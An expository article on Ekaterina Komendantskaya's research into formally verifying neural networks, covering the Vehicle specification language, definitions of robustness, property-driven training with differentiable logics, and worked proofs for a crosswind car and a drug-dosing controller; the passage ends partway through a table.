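# Ekaterina Komendantskaya on the formal verification of neural networks for AI safety

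## Who is Ekaterina Komendantskaya, and why does she want neural networks verified?

Ekaterina Komendantskaya is a computer scientist who works on mathematical proofs that software containing neural networks is safe. She is a professor at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and at the University of Southampton, and leads the Lab for AI and Verification, which she founded at Heriot-Watt in 2019. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples through training, which adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the data. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range. Komendantskaya holds that networks in safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, should come with such proofs, and that programmers need better languages to write them routinely.

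### From logic to neural networks

She came to the subject from logic, and on her Robohub author page she calls herself "a logician with keen interest in Artificial Intelligence". She took a first degree in mathematical logic at Moscow State University and a doctorate in mathematics at University College Cork, according to the CV that accompanies her talk *Ensuring Neural Networks Robustness*. She then worked at INRIA (the French computing institute), St Andrews and Dundee. Her 2007 thesis and a fellowship from 2008 to 2011, both listed on Heriot-Watt University's *My Research interests*, dealt with neural networks that compute logic programs, which are sets of facts and if-then rules from which a computer answers questions by deduction. Between the thesis and the fellowship, she spent thirteen months at INRIA with Yves Bertot, in a team that develops the theorem prover Coq.

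She then worked with John Power of the University of Bath on coalgebraic logic programming. Coalgebra is the mathematics of processes that can go on forever, such as a stream of sensor readings, and it can be used to reason about logic programs whose deductions never end. In the same years, she and Jónathan Heras applied machine learning to proofs. In their project ML4PG, they mined finished proofs in the theorem prover Coq for patterns. In a 2013 paper with Moa Johansson and Ewen Maclean, they looked for patterns in proofs written for ACL2, another theorem prover, and used them to discover lemmas, the intermediate results that a longer proof needs. Since 2019 she has mostly applied proof to machine learning instead.

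The lab opened in March 2019. Komendantskaya (2019) said in her talk *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses* that it had twelve members by the end of May: five academic staff, four PhD students and three master's students. Its largest project, AISEC ("AI Secure and Explainable by Construction"), ran from September 2020 to May 2025 on a grant of £3 million, according to her University of Southampton profile. She held the grant with David Aspinall, Robert Atkey, Verena Rieser and Burkhard Schafer, a professor of legal theory and so an unusual partner for a verification project.

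Several younger researchers in the project did much of the work that later sections describe. Matthew Daggitt came from network routing theory and had maintained the standard library of the theorem prover Agda since 2017. Wen Kokke and Luca Arnaboldi were research associates, and Marco Casadio and Natalia Slusarz were PhD students. Imandra, a company that makes a theorem prover of the same name, separately funded Remi Desmartin's doctorate. Komendantskaya's closest collaborator on solvers outside Britain has been Guy Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. She and Atkey also held a grant on logics for safe machine learning from September 2024 to August 2026, under the Safeguarded AI programme of the British research agency ARIA.

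The group has taken part in the field's main specialist meeting but has not run it. The meeting began in 2018 as a workshop, FoMLAS (Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems). Katz's 2020 call for papers does not list Komendantskaya as a chair or programme committee member. Casadio, Desmartin, Arnaboldi and Slusarz gave talks in 2022, according to the FoMLAS programme. In 2023 Komendantskaya was one of nine presenters of a tutorial on the group's language, Vehicle. The tutorial is in the proceedings edited by Amir, Isac and colleagues (2023). FoMLAS then merged with another workshop, WOLVERINE, to form the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which also hosts the yearly competition between neural network solvers. Komendantskaya sat on SAIV's programme committee in 2024, but Katz's 2024 call for papers names seven other people as chairs. Mirco Giacobbe and Anna Lukina chaired the 2025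 symposium, and Guy Avni and Christian Schilling chaired the 2026 one, according to SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026).

### What goes wrong, and the tools for proving that it does not

Logicians were drawn to neural networks by adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) shows a handwritten "0" that a network classifies correctly, but reads as a "3" with 92% confidence once a faint pattern of noise is added. A network can score very well on its test images and still have such errors close to every one of them, because a test set samples only a few of the possible inputs.

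Solvers and interactive theorem provers can both establish more than a test can. A solver takes a set of constraints and automatically either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. To prove a property, the user asks the solver for an input that breaks it; if none exists, the property holds. Z3 is a general-purpose solver, while neural network solvers such as Marabou specialise in the arithmetic of one trained network. In an interactive theorem prover, such as Agda or Coq (since renamed Rocq), a person writes the proof and the software checks each step. Interactive theorem provers can express almost any mathematical statement, but they require much more human work.

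In her 2019 talk, Komendantskaya described a "language gap" between these tools. Researchers who wanted to know whether a particular network would withstand attack used Python and a solver. Those who wanted to prove general theorems, such as how well a learning algorithm copes with unseen data, used Coq. Neither group had the other's capabilities, and neither had tools that a student could easily learn.

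### An experiment with master's students

The lab was founded in response to student demand. Heriot-Watt had opened more than a dozen master's degrees in AI and robotics, none of which routinely taught verification, and a surge of students in the 2018–19 intake asked to write dissertations on it. The lab gave them seminars and reading groups in place of the missing courses. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses* reports the results of a search for a method suited to such students, who know Python and some logic but do not intend to specialise in proof. Two of its authors, Daniel Kienitz and Pierre Le Hen, had written master's projects on the subject.

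They compared three methods on a very small neural network, a perceptron with two inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. They trained it in Python on the truth table for logical "and", which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Training gave weights of 0.19388 and 0.19472 and a bias of −0.18376. They wanted to prove that the perceptron outputs 1 whenever both inputs are at least 0.7. The slack of 0.3 represents how much an attacker could change each input.

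The proof takes one line by hand. Both weights are positive, so the sum is smallest when both inputs are 0.7, where it equals 0.7 × (0.19388 + 0.19472) − 0.18376, or about 0.088. That is above zero, so the output is always 1. The hard part was getting a machine to prove this with a method that would also work on networks too large to check by hand.

**Python with Z3** was the easiest method to learn but gave the weakest proof. Z3 cannot read a Python object, so it never deals with the perceptron. It only generates inputs between 0.7 and 1.5 on a grid the student has defined, and Python then runs the perceptron on each one. If no input fails, the student still needs a pen-and-paper proof that the grid is fine enough to stand for the whole region. Komendantskaya and colleagues point out that this proof is missing even from a well-known 2017 paper on verifying deep networks, by Xiaowei Huang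 and others, whose software their students had been studying. The grid printed in their own listing mistakenly stops at 0.95, which leaves 36 test points and omits everything above them, including the input (1,1). The omission is harmless for this perceptron, because larger inputs only raise the sum, but the program would not have warned a student whose network behaved differently. Conversion between Z3 and Python was also brittle. When the team asked Z3 for ten decimal places instead of twenty, it returned a number ending in a question mark and Python stopped with an error.

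In Coq, the perceptron is defined in the same language as the proof, so there is no gap between the two. The authors could prove that any neuron of the defined type always outputs 0 or 1, whatever its weights. Particular networks were harder to verify. Real numbers are awkward to use in Coq, so they rounded the weights to the fraction 2/10. When they asked Coq to compute the output for (1,1), it printed a few hundred lines of unevaluated code, and a proof that this output is 1 failed for the same reason. They concluded that interactive proving was "largely unusable" for checking individual networks.

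On this evidence, that conclusion is probably too harsh. The listing defines the perceptron as a lemma and closes it with the keyword Qed, which prevents Coq from using the contents in calculations, and the printed output stops exactly where the calculation needs the perceptron's bias. Closing the definition with Defined would have kept the contents available. The point about students still holds, though, because if experienced users can fall into this trap, a Python programmer in the first month of Coq will too.

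F\*, a language from Microsoft, combines Coq-style definitions with automatic calls to Z3, and it handles real numbers. The authors entered the perceptron with its weights rounded to three decimals and stated the property for all real inputs of at least 0.7, with no grid and no upper limit. F\* proved it without further help. In the paper, they call such languages promising for teaching. Komendantskaya was more guarded in the talk. An attempt to prove the output for the single input (1,1) had ended in a type error, and she judged that F\* still had "some way to go" before it could be widely used.

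There is something else in the printed weights, which Komendantskaya and colleagues do not mention. For the input (1,0) the sum is 0.19388 − 0.18376, about 0.010, so the output is 1 where "and" requires 0. The input (0,1) gives 1 too. The network they verified computes "or". They also offer a handwritten perceptron, with weights of 0.5 and a bias of −0.9, as a suitable solution for "and", and simple arithmetic gives the opposite result for that one:

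| Input | Output wanted | Trained perceptron | Handwritten perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.7,0.7) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robustness property holds for the perceptron that gets "and" wrong but not for the one that gets it right. This doesn't undermine the comparison of languages, which was the purpose of the exercise. But a proof covers only the property someone has stated, and the property that users gave F\* concerned only inputs near (1,1).

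### Why data is not enough

Komendantskaya makes her general case for specifications in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). People turn to machine learning, she writes, when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm, and so they have come to think of a network as a program that emerges from data without anyone directing the computation. Christian Szegedy and his co-authors challenged this view by finding that even the most accurate networks lack robustness, the property that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. Robustness concerns every input close to a given one, and almost none of those inputs are in any data set. She concludes that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone. Someone has to write the property down as a specification and then check the network against it.

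Taken literally, this is too strong, because a network can acquire a property by luck. The trained perceptron saw only four rows of a truth table and still turned out to have the 0.7 property. Her argument needs only the weaker claim that the training data don't determine whether a network has the property. If the bias of the handwritten version is changed from −0.9 to −0.65, it still gets all four rows of "and" right, but it now also outputs 1 at (0.7,0.7). The four rows give no reason to favour either version, so a preference for the robust one has to come from outside them.

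One response is to add more training data, especially adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the software searches near a training input at each step for the change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the result. Komendantskaya considers this a partial solution and regards the problem as unresolved. Adversarial training also still needs a specification of robustness, because someone must decide before the search starts how far an input may move and what the right answer is after it has moved.

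She made the case to a wider public with Arnaboldi and Daggitt in Robohub's *Perfecting self-driving cars*, an essay first published in The Conversation in April 2021. We can prove that x + y equals y + x without trying every pair of numbers, and they want to check self-driving cars in the same way, because no fleet could try every situation on the road. They write that a car that stops for pedestrians 99% of the time is a success in the laboratory but "a killing machine in the real world". They propose teaching networks the rules of the highway code and verifying that the networks obey them. They acknowledge that "must never" does not translate directly into a program, because rules sometimes conflict and a car may have to break one to keep another. Deciding which one to break is a job for lawyers and policymakers as well as programmers, which is why AISEC had a legal theorist among its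 grant holders.

The harder objection to Komendantskaya's programme is that verification may require a specification that is unavailable. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Robustness avoids this difficulty because it requires only that the network's answer stay the same when the image changes slightly, but a network that is consistently wrong can satisfy it. The summary of her 2021–22 project with Katz, *Neural Network Verification: in search of the missing spec*, states that without a clear specification it is hard to guarantee the absence of bugs.

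Her argument is stronger when the rule comes from physics or engineering. In the 2025 paper she considers a car, steered by a neural controller, that follows another car moving at constant speed. If the rear car closes at speed v and can brake at rate B, it needs a distance of v²/2B to avoid a collision. At 20 metres per second and 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. The specification requires the network to brake at least as hard as B whenever the gap is larger than this distance. This is a toy rule, and a car that obeyed it would brake whenever the gap was safe. But the rule is exact, covers every combination of speed and distance, and does not appear in any log of past journeys.

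Networks have an advantage over ordinary programs here because many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well. An engineer whose network fails a proof can therefore train another and deploy that instead. Komendantskaya and Aspinall pursued this idea in a project summarised by Imperial College London. In an invited talk, Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020) called methods that exploit this freedom "continuous verification" and argued that they must be built on solid programming languages. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), including Komendantskaya, later recast the field's open problems as programming-language problems. Such a language has to work with more than one tool. In the car example, a neural network solver can check the rule about braking, but showing that the rule prevents a collision takes a theorem prover that can reason about motion, and the two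 tools do not share a language. Vehicle is the group's attempt to connect them.

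## How does Vehicle connect a proof about a network to a proof about a whole system?

Vehicle is a language for stating once, in real-world units, what a neural network must do. A compiler translates this specification into the different forms that training software, neural network solvers and interactive theorem provers can read. An engineer can then use a solver's proof about a network as one step in a longer proof about the car or medical device that contains it.

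### The embedding gap

Networks rarely receive their inputs in metres or degrees, because training works better when engineers first rescale them, usually to a small range such as 0 to 1. Vehicle's online tutorial gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft is 1,800 metres away, the network receives the number −0.299. An aviation expert could check a rule about aircraft 1,800 metres apart, but a solver needs that rule written with the rescaled value.

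Some inputs aren't numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a yes-or-no input that engineers encode as 0 or 1. Solvers usually treat it as any number from 0 to 1, so they also check meaningless values such as 0.97. An engineer can restrict the solver to 0 and 1, but each such restriction makes verification much slower.

In July 2025, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, set out what a complete proof has to contain. They consider a neuro-symbolic program, which is ordinary code that calls a neural network for part of its work. Call the network f and the surrounding code s. A function e, the embedding, turns real-world quantities into the numbers that f accepts, and a function u turns the output back into real-world quantities. They write the translated network as u∘f∘e, meaning "apply e, then f, then u". The aim is to prove that the whole program, s(u∘f∘e), has a safety property Ψ.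 The proof consists of three lemmas:

| Lemma | Statement | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Ξ(f): the network f has property Ξ | Neural network solver |
| Embedding | For every network g, Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u∘g∘e): any network with Ξ has property Φ once e and u translate its inputs and outputs | None |
| System | For every component h, Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)): any component with Φ makes the whole program safe | Interactive theorem prover |

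The network f has property Ξ, so its translated version has property Φ. The program that uses it therefore has property Ψ. Komendantskaya uses the same decomposition in her paper on proof-carrying code and thanks Daggitt for the notation.

The system lemma holds for any component with property Φ, whether or not it is a neural network, so people can prove it with the methods they already use for ordinary software. The network lemma needs a solver because networks are too big for theorem provers. The largest network that anyone had verified entirely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons (the units that do a network's arithmetic), whereas solvers have handled networks with up to millions of neurons. A person can't split the work up either, because the parts of a network have no separate meanings to reason about.

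Neither solvers nor theorem provers are well suited to proving the embedding lemma. Solvers specialise in the arithmetic of networks and cannot reason about arbitrary code in e and u. In a theorem prover, a person would have to write out Ξ by hand, and Ξ is unreadable and grows with the number of inputs. For one image classifier, Cordeiro and colleagues found that a one-line definition of robustness became a couple of thousand lines in the standard format for solver queries. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap. People usually work around it by writing the specification three times, for training, the solver and the theorem prover, and judging informally that the versions agree.

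### One specification, three translations

With Vehicle, the engineer writes only Φ, e and u, and the compiler derives Ξ from them. If the compiler is correct, the engineer does not have to prove the embedding lemma by hand for each new system.

The first version of Vehicle, described in *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), linked the solver Marabou to the theorem prover Agda, with training left for future work. By 2025, Vehicle could also generate code for training. The 2025 paper credits the conception and analysis to Daggitt, Kokke, Atkey and Komendantskaya, with help from Arnaboldi. Komendantskaya did not work on the implementation, which Daggitt and Kokke did with help from Atkey and Slusarz.

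A Vehicle file specifies the network's name and its number of inputs and outputs, but not its weights. The engineer supplies the network separately, so the same file can be used to train one network and verify several others. The file also defines the rescaling and the property. The compiler rejects some mistakes immediately, such as a reference to the sixth input of a network that has five.

For training, the compiler turns the property into a penalty that measures how badly the network violates it. For verification, it rewrites the property in terms of the network's own inputs and outputs and uses Marabou to search for an input that violates it. If Marabou finds one, Vehicle converts it back into real-world units. In the tutorial, the property is that an ACAS Xu network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Vehicle reported a violation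 with the other aircraft 1,799.99 metres away, but the printed heading of 3.099997 radians is very slightly below the property's minimum of 3.10, presumably because of rounding.

Vehicle generates code for the theorem prover that declares the network as a function and states that it has the property. The code leaves out the network's weights, which would overwhelm the prover. Agda users recheck their proofs several times a minute, so running Marabou each time would be impractical. Vehicle instead saves the solver's answer with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails. This matters because companies often retrain their networks, and a proof about last month's version does not apply to the current one.

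The closest alternative is CAISAR, a platform that also lets engineers write readable specifications and apply them to several networks. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both languages, consider CAISAR's solver support stronger because it works with many solvers and can combine them, while Vehicle connects to far fewer tools. But CAISAR does not generate training penalties or code for theorem provers. It is probably the better choice for someone who only wants to check a network, and Vehicle for someone who needs to use the result in a proof about a larger system.

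### A car in a crosswind

The group's standard example is a car on a straight road, adapted from a 1990 verification problem by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Strother Moore. The road is 6 units wide, so the car must stay within 3 units of the centre. At each time step, the car is moved across the road by its own sideways velocity and by a crosswind, which changes by at most 1 per step. A sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the current and previous readings and outputs a change in velocity. The system property Ψ is that the car never leaves the road.

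Call the current reading r0 and the previous one r1. The property Φ is that, whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

−1.25 < controller(r0, r1) + 2·r0 − r1 < 1.25.

These numbers come from the car's motion. The limit of 3.25 is the edge of the road plus the sensor error. If the wind held steady and the controller did nothing, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last one, ending at twice its current position minus its previous position. The controller's output and any change in the wind add to this. The property keeps the absolute value of the controller's output plus 2·r0 − r1 below 1.25. Using readings in place of true positions adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the change in the wind adds at most 1. The total is below 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, so the car is still on the road.

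The same argument then applies to every later step. This is a proof by induction, because the car starts safe and each safe step leads to another. It gives an infinite time-horizon guarantee, meaning that the car stays safe at every future moment. Daggitt and colleagues carried out the induction in Agda.

The network works with rescaled readings. The embedding replaces each reading r by x = (r + 4)/8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1. A reading of −3.25 becomes 0.75/8 = 0.09375, and 3.25 becomes 7.25/8 = 0.90625. Turning the formula round gives r = 8x − 4, so

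2·r0 − r1 = 2(8·x0 − 4) − (8·x1 − 4) = 16·x0 − 8·x1 − 4.

Write y for the network's output. Adding 4 throughout turns Φ into the condition that 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y lies strictly between 2.75 and 5.25. A network violates this if the expression is too small or too large, so Vehicle sends Marabou two queries. Both ask for x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625, with y the network's output for them, such that:

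- 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y ≤ 2.75 in one query;
- 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y ≥ 5.25 in the other.

There are two queries because all the conditions in a Marabou query must hold together, and the expression can't be too small and too large at once. Marabou covers every real number in the range, whereas the 2019 experiment tested a grid of points. If Marabou shows that neither query has a solution, the expression is always between 2.75 and 5.25. Undoing the rescaling gives Φ for every pair of readings, and the Agda proof then gives Ψ.

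In the 2022 version, which did not yet include the rescaling, the network had over 20,000 neurons, and Marabou answered both queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop. The authors compared this with earlier proofs in Coq about networks of 10 or 20 neurons. They also called the size of their network "complete overkill". The formula r1 − 2·r0 makes the expression in Φ exactly zero, so one line of ordinary code would steer the car safely. In the 2025 paper, they describe the example as a toy. A real controller would also have to get the car to its destination and avoid obstacles. The example still shows that a solver's result can complete a theorem prover's proof, which was its purpose.

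### Why not use a fully automatic tool?

Tools such as CORA and JuliaReach verify a network and its surroundings together, without a hand-written proof. They take all the states the system could start in and calculate which states it could reach after one step, then two, and so on. The guarantee usually ends at the last step they calculate, and the calculation becomes much harder for more complicated systems or longer periods. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

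They could not prove that the car in the crosswind never leaves the road. The wind may strengthen at every step without limit, so the set of possible states keeps growing. The induction avoids this problem because it depends only on how much the wind can change in one step, not on how strong it is. But a person has to find a suitable Φ and prove the system lemma. For a system that only has to run for a minute, an automatic tool may well be the better choice.

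Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer obtained infinite time-horizon guarantees for systems with neural controllers in 2024, before Vehicle was used to do so. They used a specialised solver and KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously. They joined the two proofs with pen and paper, whereas Vehicle makes that connection in software. Teuber is now one of Daggitt and Komendantskaya's co-authors.

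### From one theorem prover to four

In the paper, published in August 2026, Daggitt and colleagues extended Vehicle from Agda to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the crosswind car safe in all four. Daggitt wrote the Agda part. Bruni, Sirman and Smart worked on Rocq, Teuber on Isabelle/HOL and Passmore on Imandra. The choice of prover matters because each has different mathematics available for describing the physical world:

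| Theorem prover | Lines of new code in the prover | Mathematics available |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | 396 | Fractions, but no standard real numbers or calculus |
| Rocq | 1,158 | Real numbers and calculus |
| Isabelle/HOL | 178 | Real numbers and calculus |
| Imandra | 1,739 | Real numbers, but no exponentials or derivatives |

Isabelle/HOL needed so little code because it already had a library for tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks take as input. The paper reports an average of 775 lines per prover, although the figures in its table average 868. Each prover also needed between 720 and 981 lines in Vehicle's compiler. This is little code compared with the 60,000 lines of Haskell behind Vehicle's training and verification, which would be a lot to rebuild for each prover.

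The paper's appendix prints the files that Vehicle generated for the car, and the Rocq file contains an error. It omits the brackets in (x + 4)/8, so the rescaling becomes x + 4/8, which only adds 0.5 to each reading. The Rocq property therefore applies to different inputs from those that Marabou checked. Vehicle is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch. The Agda file has the brackets.

### A drug-dosing controller

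The crosswind car moves in discrete steps, and its proof needs only arithmetic. For a harder test, Daggitt and colleagues verified a controller for a device that gives patients vancomycin, an antibiotic whose concentration in the blood changes continuously. Komendantskaya worked on this case with Alessandro Bruni and Alistair Sirman, her colleague at Southampton. The network has five inputs: the current drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, and outputs the dose. The team used Vehicle to train the network to meet the specification, and Marabou verified it. The proof about the whole system takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq.

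In their model, the concentration from each dose rises to a peak and then decays. The total concentration is the sum of what remains from all the doses so far, and it must never exceed a fixed safe level. The specification for the network is:

current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe level.

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Suppose that the concentration has been safe up to the moment of a new dose. The drug already in the blood only decays after that, so the total can never exceed the amount present at that moment plus the new dose's peak. The specification keeps this sum within the safe level, so the patient is safe until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The real total is usually lower than the sum, because the old drug has partly decayed by the time the new dose peaks. This makes the controller more conservative than necessary but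 doesn't affect safety.

Marabou accepts only linear conditions, which add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers, but the rise and decay of a drug involve exponentials. The method works here because the peak is proportional to the dose, so for a given patient the exponentials reduce to a fixed multiplier that Vehicle can apply to the network's output. The multiplier may have infinitely many decimal places, so the specification uses rounded upper and lower bounds, which Rocq proves correct.

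Many rules from physics don't simplify in this way. Komendantskaya's braking rule squares the speed, so Marabou can't check it as written. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) lists non-linear specifications as an open problem. By 2026, engineers could write these specifications in Vehicle, but Vehicle did not yet connect to a solver that could check them.

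The specification in the drug proof also differs slightly from the version Marabou checked, because the team had to adapt it to Marabou's limitations with strict inequalities. In the Rocq file printed in the appendix, the inequality covers concentrations only up to 99% of the safe level. Above that, the file requires only that the dose be greater than zero and less than 0.001. If the concentration is exactly at the safe level, any dose above zero pushes the sum over it, so the printed properties don't quite supply the inequality that the induction uses. The excess is tiny, and a slightly higher safe level in the theorem might be enough to absorb it.

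The authors believe that this is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover. It is still far from a proof about a real patient. The model treats the body as a single volume of blood, which they acknowledge is simplistic. They also assume that the device waits at least until one dose has peaked before giving the next, since otherwise the concentration from the previous dose could still be rising. The Rocq model holds every input except the concentration constant throughout treatment, although temperature and white blood cell count should change as an infection clears. The specification only concerns overdoses, so a controller that gave almost no drug would satisfy it.

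## What should a network be proved to do, and can it be trained to do it?

The specification for the drug-dosing controller came from pharmacology, and the one for the car came from the laws of motion. Networks that recognise images or sentences have no comparable source for a specification. According to Imperial College London, Komendantskaya and Katz's "missing spec" project aimed to find a wider range of properties that people could state precisely and prove. Its publications include a study of robustness, the property that researchers most often verify when they have no better specification.

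### Four meanings of robustness

The formal definition of robustness applies to one data point at a time. Write f for the network, x̂ for the data point, ε for the largest permitted change in the input and δ for the largest permitted change in the output. The definition is:

for every x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

The bars stand for distance, for example the largest change in any single pixel. An engineer has to choose ε, δ and the ways of measuring distance to define the property to be proved.

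In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021), Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues compared this definition with three others then in use. They presented the study at the verification conference CAV in 2022.

| Definition | What must hold for every x within ε of x̂ |
|---|---|
| Standard robustness | The output moves by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output moves by at most L times the distance from x̂ to x |
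| Classification robustness | The correct class gets the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct class gets a probability above η, for example 0.52 |

Researchers often adopted one of these definitions of robustness without stating it, because each training method implies its own. For example, adversarial training aims at standard robustness, while data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images with the same labels, aims at classification robustness.

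Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness, because if x is at most ε from x̂, the output can move by at most L × ε. The converse fails, because standard robustness lets the output jump by δ even when the input has hardly changed. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, since no other class can then have a higher probability.

Standard and classification robustness do not imply each other. Suppose a network gives a blurred digit a 51% chance of being a 7. If a little noise lowers this to 49%, the answer may switch to 9 although the output has barely changed. If the noise raises it to 91%, the answer stays the same although the output has changed a lot. Casadio and colleagues prefer standard robustness in both cases, because a network's confidence should be low for an ambiguous digit and noise should not raise it.

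Classification robustness can even be impossible to satisfy. If a 7 and a 9 in the data are less than 2ε apart, some image lies within ε of both, and the network would have to classify it as both. The authors therefore recommend avoiding both classification definitions where possible. But a car that reads road signs has to act on a single class, so classification robustness is closer to what its passengers need.

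### Training for one property and testing another

Casadio and colleagues trained four small networks on pictures of clothing and four on German traffic signs. One network in each group had ordinary training. For the others, they added a penalty for violating strong classification, standard or Lipschitz robustness. They set ε to 0.1 and both δ and L to 10, then used Marabou to check 200 test images from each collection. The table gives the percentage of images at which each property held:

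| Training | Clothing, classification | Clothing, standard | Signs, classification | Signs, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

No network was Lipschitz robust at any image, yet training for Lipschitz robustness was the best way to obtain standard robustness. The authors concluded that engineers should train for a stronger property than the one they want to verify.

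The experiment doesn't fully establish this. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness allows the output to move by at most 1, while the standard robustness test allowed 10. The Lipschitz penalty was therefore at least ten times stricter, as well as different in form. Training for standard robustness with δ = 1 would have separated the effect of strictness from the effect of form.

The penalty for strong classification robustness may also have helped so little because its threshold of 0.52 did not suit the networks' scores. That threshold makes sense for probabilities, but these networks produced scores between −100 and 100, because Marabou could not handle the usual function for turning scores into probabilities. On that scale, a class can score above 0.52 without scoring higher than the others.

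The clothing network with 100% standard robustness kept the correct class throughout the region for only 34% of images. A change of 10 in the scores can easily alter which class scores highest. A claim that a network is "100% robust" therefore means little without the definition of robustness and the value of δ.

Random testing made the networks look far more robust. On randomly altered images, standard robustness held every time and strong classification robustness held more than 98% of the time. Data augmentation has the same weakness as random testing, because random changes rarely hit the inputs that cause errors. It left the small networks less robust than ordinary training did. It helped an 18-layer network, but less than the other methods did.

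### Replacing a network that fails

These experiments were an example of continuous verification, the group's cycle of training and verifying networks. The cycle may go on indefinitely if new data keep arriving. Imperial College London describes several ways to change a network that fails verification, including retraining it with a penalty, making it smaller, or replacing its curved activation functions (the functions that neurons apply to their summed inputs) with straight pieces that solvers handle more easily. Casadio and colleagues cut their networks' hidden layer from 100 neurons to 30 so that Marabou could handle them.

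Kokke, Komendantskaya, Kienitz, Atkey and Aspinall tried to build this cycle into programming in a 2020 paper on refinement types. A type specifies a kind of value, such as a number, and a refinement type adds a condition, such as being between 0 and 1. A network's type can require it to give the same class for every input within ε of a certain point. The compiler passes this condition to a solver and rejects the program if the solver cannot prove it. The programmer writes the property in the same language as the rest of the code and doesn't have to operate the solver.

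They worked in F\* and Liquid Haskell, which rely on general-purpose solvers that work poorly on all but small networks. The group also extended Agda to support the same idea, and Vehicle later combined a specialised solver with its own specification language.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

Training needs a number to reduce, but a logical rule is only true or false. If a network violates the rule, the word "false" doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights. A differentiable logic replaces it with a measure of how badly the network violates the rule. DL2, which Marc Fischer and others published in 2019, uses these translations:

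- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0);
- "A and B" becomes the penalty for A plus the penalty for B;
- "A or B" becomes the penalty for A times the penalty for B.

In the crosswind example, a quantity calculated from the controller's output must stay between −1.25 and 1.25. If it equals 2, the upper limit gives a penalty of 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 and the lower limit gives max(−1.25 − 2, 0) = 0, so the total is 0.75. If training brings the quantity down to 1.5, the penalty falls to 0.25, and at 1.2 it is zero. For "or", the penalties are multiplied instead of added, so the result is zero if either condition holds.

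The training software searches the permitted inputs for one with a large penalty. It then calculates how each weight affects the penalty and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The network must also fit the data, so the software minimises the sum of the ordinary error and the penalty, with the penalty multiplied by 0.2 in the CAV experiments.

This procedure gives no guarantee, because the search may miss the worst input and the software may accept a small violation to fit the data better. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that researchers generally assume training can, in theory, achieve the property they want to verify. The networks trained for standard robustness had that property at only 65.8% of the clothing images and 24% of the signs, so a solver still has to check the result. Property-driven training worked better for the 2026 drug-dosing controller, which passed Marabou's check.

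### Why the choice of logic matters

DL2 is one of several translations. Others come from fuzzy logics, which are much older and give each statement a degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The network is trained to raise this degree. In Gödel's version, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two degrees. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, improving the second doesn't change the result. Product logic multiplies them to get 0.18, so improving either one helps. Researchers call this property shadow-lifting, and it lets training make progress on every part of a rule.

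But multiplication and addition count a condition every time it appears. If an engineer writes the 1.25 rule twice, DL2 doubles the penalty from 0.75 to 1.5, although the meaning hasn't changed. Ideally, "A and A" would have the same value as A, and the position of brackets in a long "and" would not matter. Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas proved that no translation of "and" can have both of these properties and shadow-lifting too. In their own logic, STL, the position of brackets does matter.

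Affeldt, Bruni, Komendantskaya, Slusarz and Kathrin Stark defined six logics in one framework in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024), and used Coq to check proofs of the logics' properties. They also checked soundness, which means that a formula is true if its translation counts as fully true.

| Logic | "A and A" equals A | Brackets can move | Shadow-lifting | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
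| Gödel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yager | No | Yes | No | No |
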